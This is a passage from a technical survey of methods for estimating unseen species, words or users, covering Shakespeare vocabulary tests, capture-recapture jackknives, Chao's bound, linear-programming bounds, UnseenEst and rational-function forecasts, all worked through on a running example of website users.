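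The slope test was the best at telling authors apart. It measures whether the ratio of found to forecast words rises or falls as the words become more familiar. A slope of zero means that the poem has Shakespeare's mix of very rare and fairly rare words. Marlowe used too many of the rarest words (a slope of −0.323) and Jonson too few (0.229). The disputed poem passed, with a slope of −0.075 and a standard error of 0.09.

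Sams and Matthews report in *On the use of Thisted & Efron's technique to determine authorship* that all three rivals failed the slope test and Shakespeare's four poems passed. Some of the margins were small. Donne failed with −0.138 while one Shakespeare poem passed with −0.127, and both values have standard errors of about 0.09. The test's reputation also rests on these same seven poems, a very small sample.

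Thisted and Efron concluded that the new poem fits Shakespeare's usage about as well as his own four poems do, which is a reason not to reject him as the author. But a poem by a contemporary with similar habits would also pass, and the test does not show how many such writers there were.

The counts themselves depend on editorial decisions. Sams and Matthews found nine new words in the version that Thisted and Efron used but ten in the Oxford edition. They also noticed that Thisted and Efron had put "passed" among the words with three earlier uses. The poem rhymes it with "last", so the right entry is "pass'd", which has 45. (They never published their essay, and Matthews later said that it contained major errors, so I would not lean on its more elaborate calculations.)

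### The poem as a test of forecasting

The disputed poem is a weak test of the forecasting method, because the forecast applies only if Shakespeare wrote it. The four genuine poems are a better test. Together they contain 362 words that are absent from or rare in his other works, compared with a forecast total of 293, and each poem exceeded its own forecast. If words occurred independently, the standard deviation of the total would be about 17, so an excess of 69 is far too large to be chance.

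One likely reason is that most of Shakespeare's works are plays, and a short lyric may use more uncommon words than dialogue. This is a mild case of the problem Efron and Thisted had illustrated with business letters. *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace's (1963) study of the disputed *Federalist* papers, also warns that a text's topic strongly affects how often its author uses particular words.

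Topic also makes words cluster. A scene about a siege brings in several military words. Like users who arrive in groups, these words are not independent, so they widen the margin of error. A word also tends to recur within a few lines, which makes the forecast of new words too low. Suppose we cut the known works into about 2,062 pieces, each as long as the poem. Each of the 14,376 words used only once falls in a single piece, for an average of 6.97 per piece, which is exactly the forecast. But a word that Shakespeare used three times in one speech and nowhere else is also new when its piece is compared with the rest, and the forecast leaves it out. Repeat visits within one afternoon cause the same error in forecasts based on visit counts.

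The poem can't test forecasts beyond r = 1, because its pilot was about 2,000 times as long as its follow-up. Orlitsky and colleagues later tested such forecasts on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. Using a damped estimator with slightly different weights, they forecast the play's full vocabulary from part of its text. A random 20% of the words (r = 4) was enough for an accurate estimate. Random selection guarantees exchangeability, so they repeated the experiment with consecutive words from the start of the play and reached similar conclusions. Clustering within the play evidently did not ruin the forecast, though a single play varies less in subject and form than a lifetime's writing.

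## 1978 to 2014: Capture-recapture and the jackknife

Wildlife researchers usually want to know how many animals live in an area, including those never trapped. This total, S + φ₀, is harder to estimate than the number of new animals that will appear in a stated period, but one method for estimating it, the jackknife, was later adapted to make forecasts of that kind.

### Marking and recapturing

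The oldest method needs two samples. A researcher catches some rabbits, marks them, releases them and catches a second batch. If she marked 300 rabbits and 30% of the second batch carry marks, the 300 are probably about 30% of the population, so there are about 1,000 rabbits. In general the estimate is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of animals in both. It is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, after Lincoln and C. G. J. Petersen, who marked plaice in the 1890s. Lincoln used returned leg bands to estimate the number of ducks in 1930 (Krebs, 2021).

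The method assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,000 rabbits are bold, with a 50% chance of being caught each night, and 500 are shy, with a 10% chance. Each night's catch is then about 300 rabbits, 250 of them bold. About 130 rabbits are caught on both nights (125 bold and five shy), so the estimate is 300 × 300/130 ≈ 692. This is too low because most of the marked rabbits are bold, and bold rabbits are more likely to be caught again.

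The size of the error depends on the coefficient of variation of the capture probabilities, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The estimate is roughly the true number divided by one plus the square of this coefficient. For the rabbits the coefficient is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, so the estimate is the true number divided by 1.44.

In the running example, an average pair of days has 259 active users on each day and 94 who are active on both. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is therefore about 709 users in total, although 900 had already appeared.

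### Leaving out one day at a time

Burnham and Overton (1978), in *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary*, gave each animal its own capture probability instead of assuming that all were equal. Each animal's probability stays the same throughout the study, and the probabilities can follow any distribution. Burnham and Overton proved that, under this model, the frequency counts contain all the relevant information in the data.

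Their estimator uses the jackknife, a general technique that Maurice Quenouille proposed and John Tukey developed. *On the Use of the Jackknife to Compare RXY Statistics* describes how the technique removes each observation in turn, recalculates the statistic, and uses the results to estimate its bias or variance. Here each observation is a whole day, and the statistic is S, the number of distinct users. S is a biased estimate of the total N because it leaves out everyone who hasn't come yet.

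Burnham and Overton assumed that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the number of days, so that after D days S = N − a/D for some constant a. There are two unknowns, N and a, so a second equation is needed, and leaving out a day provides it. If we delete Monday, we lose only the users whose single active day was Monday. Each of the 500 one-day users disappears in exactly one of the seven possible deletions, so the average six-day count is 900 − 500/7 = 828.6. The two equations are

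900 = N − a/7 and 828.6 = N − a/6.

Multiplying the first by seven and the second by six and then subtracting removes a, which leaves N = 6,300 − 4,971 = 1,329. For a pilot of D₀ days the same steps give the first-order jackknife:

N = S + φ₁(D₀ − 1)/D₀.

It puts the number of people never seen at 500 × 6/7 = 429.

The assumption about the shortfall fits the example badly. With a = 3,000, it implies 1,500 new users on day 2 and 100 on day 6, but the actual counts were 164 and 80. Real arrivals fall much more slowly than the curve. Extended forward, the curve predicts only 214 new users in week 2.

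A more flexible curve has a second term, in 1/D². Fitting it means leaving out pairs of days as well as single days, and the result is the second-order jackknife:

N = S + φ₁(2D₀ − 3)/D₀ − φ₂(D₀ − 2)²/(D₀(D₀ − 1)).

In the example the two corrections are 786 and −107, so 679 people remain unseen. Higher orders continue the pattern:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users never seen | 429 | 679 | 837 | 940 | 1,003 |
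| Standard error | 28 | 44 | 59 | 73 | 83 |

As with the damped series for Shakespeare, a higher order reduces the bias but adds noise. Burnham and Overton's *Robust estimation of population size when capture probabilities vary among animals*, published in 1979, gives a rule for choosing the order. The analyst starts with the first order and moves up one order at a time, stopping when the next estimate does not differ significantly from the current one.

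The rule's stopping condition is never met in the running example. Moving from the first order to the second adds 250 users, about 16 times the standard error of that difference. Moving from the fourth to the fifth adds 63, about five times its standard error. Analysts seldom go past the fifth order, so they would end up with its estimate of 1,003. The usual 95% intervals for the first and fifth orders don't overlap, because the standard errors don't account for bias.

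### Chao's lower bound

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, looked for a method that would work when most individuals appear only once or twice. Her estimate of the total is

N = S + φ₁²/(2φ₂).

Under the Poisson model, the expected number of people with rate λ who are seen once is λ times the expected number who are never seen. φ₀ is therefore φ₁ times the average of 1/λ among the people seen once. We don't know that average, but Good's adjusted count estimates the average of λ for the same people as 2φ₂/φ₁, or 0.72 in the example. The average of 1/λ is always at least one divided by the average of λ, so φ₀ must be at least 500/0.72 = 694.

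The formula is exact only if everyone seen once has the same rate. If half of them had a rate of 0.2 and the other half had a rate of 1.24, the average rate would still be 0.72, but there would be about 1,450 unseen people for every 500 seen once. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the expected number unseen.

The Poisson model is slightly inaccurate for a seven-day pilot. When each user is either active or inactive on each of D₀ days, the same argument gives a bound that is (D₀ − 1)/D₀ times the Poisson bound, or 595 in the example.

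The first-order jackknife's estimate of 429 is well below this bound. It falls below the bound whenever φ₁ is more than twice φ₂, which is common in data with many rare visitors. The estimate also looks too low next to the Good–Toulmin forecast of 400 new users in week 2 alone. If both figures were right, nearly everyone still missing would arrive in week 2, leaving only 29 people for all later weeks. But the service was still gaining 72 new users a day at the end of week 1. The 30 everyday users make the week-2 forecast a little high, but dropping them lowers it only to 370. So 429 is better read as an estimate of how many people might come soon than as a count of everyone still missing.

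### Tests on populations of known size

Chao compared the methods on two experiments in which the researchers knew the true total. In the first, Edwards and Eberhardt had put 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a four-acre pen and trapped them for 18 nights, catching 76 different animals. A standard estimator that assumes every rabbit is equally likely to be caught gives 96. The third-order jackknife gives 159, and Chao's formula gives 134.

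In the second experiment, Carothers treated the 420 taxis of Edinburgh as a wild population and recorded which ones passed his observation points. Chao analysed 14 subsets of his data, each covering five days. The jackknife estimates were all too low, ranging from 192 to 407, and only one of the 14 confidence intervals contained 420. Chao's own estimates ranged from 253 to 691. Her recommended intervals were much wider, one running from 323 to 1,626, but 13 of the 14 contained the true number.

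In her simulations, the jackknife was much more accurate in longer studies. In four populations of 400 animals each, with an average capture probability of 5% a night, it averaged about 229 after five nights, and none of its intervals contained 400. After ten nights it averaged between 340 and 368, and was about as accurate as her formula. A one-week pilot, with more than half of its users seen only once, looks more like the five-night studies.

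Penned rabbits and taxis may not behave like wild animals. Grimm, Gruber and Henle (2014), in *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation*, used geckos living on seven huts in an Australian national park. Researchers caught and marked them repeatedly from 1985 to 1987. The population was nearly closed: in two years, only one gecko moved in from the nearest tree, and it went back. (Ecologists have other models for populations that animals freely join and leave.)

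For each trapping period, Grimm and colleagues built a reference population from every gecko caught then or later, leaving out those not yet born at the time. They then checked what each method would have estimated from that period alone. They used a version of the jackknife that interpolates between orders.

| | Nov 1985 | Jan 1986 | Mar 1986 | Nov 1986 | Jan 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geckos caught | 77 | 98 | 137 | 99 | 84 |
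| Reference population | 194 | 183 | 196 | 135 | 107 |
| Lincoln–Petersen | 132 | 124 | 161 | 139 | 104 |
| Jackknife | 154 | 160 | 207 | 161 | 134 |
| Chao | 151 | 146 | 188 | 146 | 124 |

The first two columns are the best test, because the researchers had many later chances to catch any gecko they had missed. The jackknife estimates in those columns were 21% and 13% too low, and Chao's were lower still. The later reference populations probably lack some geckos that were hard to catch, so the overestimates in the last two columns may be partly an artefact. Chao's intervals contained the reference number in all five periods, and the jackknife's did in three. In a stricter version of the test, which used only geckos that researchers caught again in a later period, each method's intervals contained the reference number in four of the five periods.

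More elaborate models, with covariates such as a gecko's age and hut, did worse, although Grimm and colleagues had expected them to do better. The jackknife and Chao's estimate were among the better of the 12 methods, but neither was reliable for the hardest-to-catch animals.

### Why the counts cannot settle the total

Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of heterogeneity can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes. Researchers can't tell these models apart even with a very large sample, so a better estimator would not remove this difficulty.

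A two-day pilot is enough to see why. Suppose 200 users came on one day and 100 came on both. Each of these populations would produce exactly those counts on average:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | 400 people with a 50% daily chance | 75 people who come every day and 625 with a 20% chance |
| Seen on one day | 200 | 200 |
| Seen on both days | 100 | 100 |
| Never seen | 100 | 400 |
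| New on day 3 | 50 | 80 |

More days of data rule out some pairs like this one but always leave others. Let p be a user's daily probability of appearing. Apart from chance variation, the counts from D₀ days determine N times the average of p, N times the average of p², and so on up to the power D₀, but not N itself.

This problem arises even without people who almost never appear, since everyone in the table has at least a 20% chance of appearing each day. Link (2004) makes this point in general in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models*. He adds that the data can identify the total once we assume a particular family of distributions for p, but that we cannot use the data to choose between families.

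In *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) replied to Link with a criterion for when the total is identifiable within a family. Link answered that the problem arises between families, as Mao (2008) recounts in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*. In *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, Farcomeni and Tardella (2009) argued that Link had used a conditional likelihood and that the complete likelihood overcomes the problem.

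This last reply has some merit, but it probably offers little practical help. In the two-day example, the number of people seen would vary from one study to the next with a standard deviation of about 9 for population A and 12 for population B. An analyst with a single study has only one such number, 300, which fits both populations.

*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) still calls for a plausible identifying assumption in work such as counting casualties of armed conflict and victims of modern slavery.

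Another response is to estimate only the number of individuals whose capture probability is above some threshold. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) proposed this in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* and found that it gives substantially smaller errors, even when the analyst wants to know the total.

A forecast for a stated period has a similar effect, because people who rarely appear contribute little to it. Population B has four times as many unseen people as population A, but only 1.6 times as many new users on day 3. The number of new users also cannot exceed rφ₁, which is 100 here, while the total has no such limit. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (Gravel, 2014) concludes that a single-number forecast still needs assumptions, but that the data confine the answer to a finite range when the future sample is finite. Gravel calculated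 this range by linear programming.

### Gravel's harmonic jackknife

Gravel wanted to know how many new genetic variants a study would find if it sequenced more people. A variant is a position in the genome where some people differ from a reference sequence. Camerlenghi, Favaro and colleagues (2022), in *Scaled Process Priors for Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of the Unseen Genetic Variation*, call this kind of prediction the unseen-features problem, because each sample can show many features, whereas a butterfly belongs to only one species. Daily records of users have the same form, with a variant corresponding to a user and a sequenced chromosome to a day.

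Burnham and Overton's curve, N − a/D, levels off at a fixed total. Gravel objected that the curve fails even in the simplest model of human genetics, the standard neutral model, which assumes a constant population size, random mating and mutations that don't affect survival. In that model, the number of variants found on exactly j chromosomes is proportional to 1/j, as in Corbet's rule for butterflies, so the number of distinct variants grows roughly as the logarithm of the sample size and never levels off.

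He therefore replaced the powers of 1/D with powers of a harmonic number. Let V(n) be the number of distinct variants in n samples, and let H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). The assumption is that

V(n) = b₀ + b₁H(n) + b₂H(n)² + …

up to some chosen order. Leaving out samples supplies the equations for the constants, just as before, and the forecast is the difference between V at the larger sample size and V at the present one. As *More for less* (2019) notes, the result is again a weighted sum of the frequency counts.

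The first-order version is easy to calculate by hand. It assumes that the number of new users on each day is b₁ divided by the number of earlier days. If we delete one of the seven days, we lose 71.4 users on average, so b₁ = 6 × 71.4 = 429, the same number as in the first-order estimate of the total. Day 8 should then bring 429/7 = 61 new users, day 9 should bring 429/8 = 54, and day 14 should bring 33. The total for week 2 is 313, compared with 214 on Burnham and Overton's curve.

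This curve still falls too quickly for the example, since it implies 86 new users on day 6, when there were 80. Higher orders correct for that:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users in one week | 313 | 364 | 363 | 361 | 362 |
| New users in three weeks | 618 | 798 | 793 | 777 | 782 |

From the second order on, the forecasts barely change, whereas the estimates of the total keep rising. The forecasts are also close to the Good–Toulmin forecast of 400 for one week and the damped forecast of 785 for three. However, the invented counts are unusually smooth. Gravel warns that random variation in real counts can produce large errors, especially at high orders.

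### Tests on human variants

Gravel tested the method on data from the 1000 Genomes Project, which covered the protein-coding parts of the genomes of 1,092 people from 14 populations. He drew random subsamples of 10, 20 and 50 people and forecast the number of variants in the next larger subsample or in the whole population. The harmonic jackknife's forecasts were within a few percent of the actual number. Forecasts from the third-order Burnham–Overton jackknife and from a model that assumed a beta distribution for the variant frequencies were too low for most populations.

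The harmonic jackknife's forecasts were unbiased, but Gravel's 95% intervals for them contained the true number only 68% of the time. Gravel calculated the intervals as if the sample were perfectly uniform, but some populations included close relatives or people of recently mixed ancestry, and one unusual person could skew a small subsample. Without those populations, the figure rose to 86%.

*A continuum of admixture in the Western Hemisphere*, a study of genomes from the African diaspora, reports that the history of modern humans has made most populations differ considerably from the standard neutral model. The jackknife's higher-order terms can account for part of the difference.

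The method depends more heavily on random sampling. The 1000 Genomes populations gave very different forecasts, so a curve fitted to one would have misled researchers about another. In a second project, which recruited patients in comparable ways at several centres, the groups' forecasts agreed closely. The harmonic curve also has no upper limit, and Gravel notes that Burnham and Overton's curve may become the better choice once a sample is so large that new sites start to run out. The same could happen on a service with a small, fixed set of users.

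### How accuracy falls with distance

The jackknife's reliability at different distances can be checked without any data. A user with daily probability p misses a seven-day pilot and then appears in a D₁-day follow-up with probability (1 − p)⁷(1 − (1 − p)^D₁). The jackknife's weights on the frequency counts imply a contribution for the same user, and the closer the two are for every p, the less the mix of users matters. Gravel made this comparison for samples of 100 chromosomes. For the running example, the third-order harmonic jackknife counts the following numbers for every 100 new users that each group should supply:

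| Follow-up | Extremely rare users | 1% daily chance | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (r = 1) | 96 | 98 | 103 | 106 |
| 3 weeks (r = 3) | 88 | 93 | 115 | 129 |
| 9 weeks (r = 9) | 70 | 89 | 168 | 192 |

One week ahead, the forecast for each of the four groups is within 6% of the correct figure, so the total should be about right for almost any mix of them. At nine weeks, the total can be right only if the undercount of rare users offsets the overcount of the others. Gravel found the same pattern with his chromosomes. His forecasts were accurate for any distribution of frequencies when the sample doubled, but they were sensitive to the model when the sample grew tenfold. He recommends also running linear programming and discarding the jackknife's forecast if it falls outside the range that linear programming gives.

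## 2016: Linear programming and the forecasting of rare genetic variants

Gravel recommends checking the jackknife with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those unknowns. Computers can solve such problems with thousands of unknowns and prove that no better answer exists.

The method suits this problem because expected frequency counts are weighted sums too. If we knew how many users there were at each rate of appearance, we could calculate how many of them should appear once, twice and so on. With linear programming we can work backwards, by listing the possible rates, treating the number of users at each rate as unknown, and looking for a population whose expected counts match the observed ones. Unlike Fisher's approach, this doesn't require the rates to follow a particular curve, but it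 still assumes that each user's rate stays the same throughout.

### The program for a seven-day pilot

Suppose that the list, or grid, of possible daily chances runs from 0.1% to 100%, with each chance 10% larger than the last. That makes about 74 chances, p₁, p₂ and so on. The unknowns are N₁, N₂, …, the numbers of users with each chance. Write B(k, p) for the probability that a user with daily chance p is active on exactly k of the seven days, which is the binomial probability C(7, k)pᵏ(1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ. The constraints are

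Σⱼ Nⱼ B(k, pⱼ) = φₖ for k = 1, 2, …, 7, and Nⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

The quantity of interest is the number of new users in a follow-up of D₁ days:

U = Σⱼ Nⱼ (1 − pⱼ)⁷ (1 − (1 − pⱼ)^D₁).

We solve the program twice, once for the smallest U and once for the largest. For the running example, a very fine grid gives two extreme populations with only four rates each. The table shows them with rounded rates.

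| | Small population | Large population |
|---|---|---|
| Rare visitors | 1,471 people with a 6.4% daily chance | 35,255 people with a 0.1% daily chance |
| Occasional visitors | 292 with a 34% chance | 654 with an 18% chance |
| Frequent visitors | 57 with a 75% chance | 126 with a 55% chance |
| Near-daily visitors | 22 who come every day | 38 with a 96% chance |
| Never seen in the pilot | 942 | 35,173 |
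| New users in one week | 358 | 367 |
| New users in three weeks | 711 | 889 |
| New users in nine weeks | 928 | 2,303 |

Both populations produce all seven frequency counts on average. They differ mainly in who the 500 one-day users are. In the small population, 443 of them visit about once every 16 days. In the large population, 245 of them visit about once in three years, and another 35,000 people like them didn't come that week.

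An equal blend of the two populations would match the counts just as well, so every forecast between the two extremes is also possible. The two extremes hardly differ for one week, but for nine weeks the larger forecast is about two and a half times the smaller.

The lowest rate on the grid has little effect on most of these forecasts. Without any minimum, the upper limit for three weeks would rise only from 889 to 892. But the total depends heavily on it. If the minimum were 0.01% a day instead of 0.1%, the large population could contain about 350,000 people.

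We can use the ranges to check the earlier forecasts. The first-order harmonic jackknife gave 313 new users in one week and 618 in three, both below their ranges, so by Gravel's rule we should discard it. The higher-order forecasts all fall within the ranges. The Good–Toulmin forecast of 400 for one week is above the one-week range.

### Bounds when the counts are noisy

These ranges treat the observed counts as if they were exact averages. Real counts vary by chance, and Gravel notes that no population is then likely to match them exactly, so the linear program will probably have no solution.

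Efron and Thisted dealt with this in 1976 by requiring each expected count to fall within a range around the observed one. They estimated how many new words would appear in undiscovered works by Shakespeare ten times as long as the known ones, and their lower limit was 34,640. Shakespeare must have known any word that would appear in those works, which explains their figure of about 35,000 for the words he knew but never used. Their upper limit of 86,600 is not a limit on his vocabulary, because a longer text could contain more new words.

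Allowing for noise widens the ranges in the running example. φ₁ typically varies by about 22 users by chance, and φ₂ by about 13. If the true averages could differ from the observed counts by that much, the range for one week would grow from 358–367 to about 320–405, and the range for three weeks from 711–889 to about 580–1,050. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the other five counts vary as well.

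Gravel instead merged some of the counts. The exact frequencies of common variants reveal little about the unseen ones, so he kept the lowest counts separate, combined the next two, then the next four, and so on. He kept as many counts separate as he could while the linear program still had a solution. To account for sampling noise, he repeatedly resampled the data, recalculated the range each time, and used the spread of the lower and upper limits. For a single forecast, he took the midpoint of the range, which in the running example is about 800 new users in three weeks.

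Gravel's unknowns differ slightly from the ones above. He imagined that the final sample had already been collected, and his unknowns were the numbers of variants found on exactly one, two, three or more of its chromosomes. The pilot is then a random selection from that sample. He could tighten the limits by treating the final sample as a random selection from a larger population.

To see how wide the range would be, he simulated a population of 1,000 and forecast how many distinct variants 200 chromosomes would contain, including those already found in the pilot. He assumed an infinitely long genome, which removes the noise from the counts.

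| Chromosomes in the pilot | r | Range, as a percentage of the correct number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 78–167 |
| 20 | 9 | 96–106 |
| 50 | 3 | 99.9999–100.0001 |

The last row is surprisingly different from the running example, where r is also 3. Adding the 900 users already seen gives a total of between 1,611 and 1,789 after four weeks, or about 5% either side of the midpoint. The populations differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the number of counts, since a pilot of 50 chromosomes gives up to 50 equations and a pilot of seven days gives only seven.

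Noise greatly reduces this precision. In a realistic model of human genetics, Gravel found that a pilot covering 5% of the population could predict the total number of variants to within 6% if the genome were infinite. With ten million variants in the population, the error could reach 35%, and reducing it to about 6% would require a pilot covering about 15% of the population.

### Choosing one population

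An experimenter usually wants a single number. This could be the midpoint of the range or a forecast calculated from one plausible population.

Valiant and Valiant (2017), in *Estimating the Unseen*, give a small example of the difficulty. Suppose ten draws from an unknown population produce ten different members. This would happen more than 99% of the time whether the population had 10,000 equally common members or 100,000, so the data offer almost no reason to prefer either size. Valiant and Valiant choose the smaller, on the principle that we should infer no more unseen members than we need to explain the data.

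The method uses two linear programs. The first finds the population whose expected counts are closest to the observed counts. The second finds the population with the fewest members among those that fit nearly as well. In the running example, the method would choose a population close to the small one, so its three-week forecast would be near the bottom of the range or a little below it. I don't see a strong reason to expect real websites to be that simple, but the rule at least gives a definite answer.

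The approach took time to become usable. In a 2013 conference paper, also called *Estimating the Unseen*, Valiant and Valiant describe the estimator they had published two years earlier as "not practically viable". Its linear program had no objective, so it could return any population that satisfied the constraints, and it needed an accurate upper limit on the number of members.

The newer method's guarantee about the total again depends on a minimum rate. If each draw from a population of k members has at least a 1/k chance of producing any given member, a sample of order k/log k, which can be smaller than the population, is enough to estimate k to within a small percentage. Valiant and Valiant also prove that no method can do this with a sample of smaller order.

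They also tried the method on *Hamlet*, using a passage to estimate how many distinct words the whole play contains, leaving out stage directions and proper nouns. They knew the minimum rate because the play has about 25,000 words and each distinct word must occur at least once. They built that minimum into the grid, so they skipped the second program. A continuous passage containing 10% of the play was enough to get very close to the true figure of 4,268. The estimates were slightly low, perhaps because related words cluster.

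A website has no equivalent of the play's length. Some people might visit only once in ten years, and the experimenter would have to decide whether to include them in the grid.

### How UnseenEst works

*Quantifying unobserved protein-coding variants in human populations* (Zou, Valiant and colleagues, 2016) introduced UnseenEst, which adapts this approach to genetics. It estimates how many new variants researchers would find by sequencing hundreds of thousands of people. Most unseen variants are very rare, and their frequencies depend on the population's history and on natural selection. A variant that disables an important gene, for example, tends to stay rare. A single assumed frequency curve could therefore fit one type of variant well and another badly.

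UnseenEst looks for the population that minimises

Σₖ |φₖ − Σⱼ Nⱼ B(k, pⱼ)| / √(φₖ + 1),

where no Nⱼ can be negative. B(k, p) is now the probability that a variant with frequency p appears on exactly k of the sequenced chromosomes. The expression adds up the gaps between the observed and expected counts, so real data always have a solution even when no population matches them exactly.

The program divides each gap by roughly the amount that chance would produce. In the running example, a gap of ten users adds 0.45 to the total if it is in φ₁, where the observed count is 500, and 2.2 if it is in φ₆, where the count is 20. Without this weighting, the program could leave large relative errors in the smaller counts. The 1 under the square root prevents division by zero when a count is zero.

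Absolute values aren't weighted sums, so a linear program can't minimise them directly. The standard solution is to add two unknowns for each count, one for the amount by which the population overshoots the count and one for the amount by which it falls short. The program then minimises the weighted sum of these extra unknowns.

UnseenEst applies the linear program to rare variants and uses the observed frequencies of common ones, as *More for less* explains. If a variant appears on 3,000 of 10,000 chromosomes, its frequency is very close to 30%, and there is no need to infer it from the other variants. The number of variants that appear exactly 3,000 times might be 0, 1 or 2 by chance, so fitting the linear program to that number would only add noise.

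Valiant and Valiant use a rule to decide automatically which counts φₖ to include in the linear program. They add up the frequency counts within about √k of k. If the sum is no more than 2√k, the data there are too sparse, and they use the observed frequencies instead. For φ₇ in the running example, the nearby counts add up to 130, above the limit of 5.3. By this rule, all seven counts belong in the program.

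The remaining choice is the grid, which Zou and colleagues specify as a discrete set of frequencies between 0 and 1. Valiant and Valiant started theirs at 1/n², where n is the number of observations, and made each value 1.1 times the previous one. This puts many points at low frequencies, where small absolute differences matter most. When they tested estimates of a different quantity, entropy, a finer grid or a lower starting point made almost no difference.

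Once the program has found a population, the forecast takes one line. The expected number of distinct variants on N chromosomes is

Σⱼ Nⱼ (1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ),

and subtracting the number already seen gives the number of new ones.

### Exomes and tumours

Zou and colleagues tested UnseenEst on data from the Exome Aggregation Consortium (ExAC), which had collected the protein-coding regions of 60,706 people's genomes. They randomly divided the chromosomes into ten groups, fitted the model to one group and forecast how many distinct variants the whole collection would contain. This forecast corresponds to r = 9.

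The forecasts were accurate for every population and type of variant tested. The jackknife's forecasts were too low in every population. Its error bars were very narrow because they measured only the random variation in the first few counts, which is small in such a large sample.

The test was in one respect easier than a real forecast, because a random tenth of a collection resembles the other nine tenths, while a future project may recruit different kinds of people.

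For their main forecast, Zou and colleagues selected 33,778 people from ExAC to match the ancestry of the US population in the 2010 census. They then predicted what researchers would find in 500,000 people:

| Type of variant | Distinct variants | Share of all possible variants of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymous (leaves the protein unchanged) | 3.4 million | 18% |
| Missense (changes one building block of the protein) | 7.5 million | 12% |
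| Loss-of-function (probably disables the gene) | 400,000 | 7.5% |

Even half a million people would therefore reveal only a small part of the possible variation. But a forecast of the number of groups can level off long before a forecast of the number of distinct members, and this happened with genes, because many variants can disable the same gene. In ExAC, about 10,000 genes had loss-of-function variants in at least ten people. Zou and colleagues expected 14,000 such genes in a sample of 250,000 people, and thought the number would level off at around 16,000.

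Extrapolating from 33,778 people to 500,000 means r is about 14, beyond the r = 9 used in the validation. Beyond 500,000 people, the confidence intervals became wide because the forecasts depended on variants too rare to have appeared in ExAC. Zou and colleagues warned that actual projects would not match the census exactly and that the forecasts would need adjusting. A sample with ExAC's mix of ancestries, which included more South and East Asian people, would have yielded slightly more synonymous and missense variants.

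*More for less* tested UnseenEst with much smaller pilots. The paper used tumour data from 10,295 patients with 33 types of cancer, split the patients with each type into 20 groups, and forecast the total number of variants from one group at a time. UnseenEst was about as accurate as the harmonic jackknife and the paper's own Bayesian method, and more accurate than a damped Good–Toulmin estimator and an older Bayesian model.

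To get these results, however, the researchers had to raise the frequency below which a variant counts as rare. Zou and colleagues suggest 1%, but with that setting the program was numerically unstable and its predictions were poor, especially with small pilots. The researchers therefore used 20%. In another analysis of the tumour data, the program sometimes failed to converge.

The 1% cutoff probably worked badly because the pilots were so small. The average pilot had only about 16 patients, so a variant found in a single patient had an observed frequency of about 6%. Every variant in such a pilot would count as common, which would leave the linear program with almost no data.

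### Seven counts and too many answers

The same thing would happen with a week of user data. Someone who came on one day out of seven has an observed frequency of 14%, so a 1% line would put every user in the common group. Even a 20% line would leave only φ₁ for the program. Putting all seven counts into the program, as Valiant and Valiant's rule would, avoids this problem, but the answer is then no longer unique. The small and large populations, and every blend of them, match the counts in the running example exactly, so they all have a total error of zero. Zou and colleagues' formula doesn't specify which of these to use, so the three-week forecast could be anything from 711 to 889, depending on which solution the software finds.

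Genetic data are much less ambiguous. A tenth of ExAC contains about 12,000 copies of most genes, enough to distinguish a variant with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 from one at 1 in 5,000. Seven days of data can't separate users with such low daily chances of appearing, because nearly all of those who appear will do so exactly once. Having more users would make the seven counts less noisy but would not increase the number of counts. In the running example, the range of 711 to 889 would stay just as wide proportionally even if the service had a million times as many users.

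More days would help, since each one adds an equation and gives rare visitors another chance to return. Dividing the week into 168 hours would also produce more counts, but it would break the assumptions behind them, because people who are active at 8 p.m. are more likely than usual to be active at 9 p.m., and few of them visit at 4 a.m. Beraha and colleagues, whose A/B tests typically have seven-day pilots, warn that methods based on frequency counts can become much less accurate when the forecast extends far beyond a short pilot.

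## From 2016: How far ahead a forecast can reach without assumptions about rare users

One approach uses linear programming to find populations that fit the counts, then forecasts from those populations. Other researchers keep the Good–Toulmin series and try to stop its values from growing too large when r is above 1. Their work has led to a practical tool for geneticists and a theory of how far ahead any forecast can be accurate.

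### A ratio of polynomials

The practical tool came first, from Timothy Daley and Andrew Smith in 2013. They worked on DNA sequencing, in which a machine reads fragments from a prepared sample. Many fragments are copies of ones it has already read, so a laboratory may do a short run first to forecast how many new fragments a longer run would find. The longer run may be ten times the size of the short one, and the Good–Toulmin series cannot give a usable forecast that far ahead. GEN, a biotechnology news site, quotes Daley on the old model: "the way it has been used makes it highly unstable in most applications".

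As Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) explain in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, Daley and Smith replaced the series with a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. They chose it so that its own expansion begins with the same terms as the series. In the running example, the simplest such function is

U = 500r/(1 + 0.36r).

Its expansion starts with 500r − 180r², just like the Good–Toulmin series. But at r = 3 it gives 721 new users instead of 56,580, and as r grows it levels off at 1,389. A longer fraction can match more of the counts. Matching the first four gives

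U = (500r + 169.2r²)/(1 + 0.698r + 0.0714r²),

which is 809 at r = 3. Matching six gives 816. (Daley and Smith's software, PreSeq, differs in detail.)

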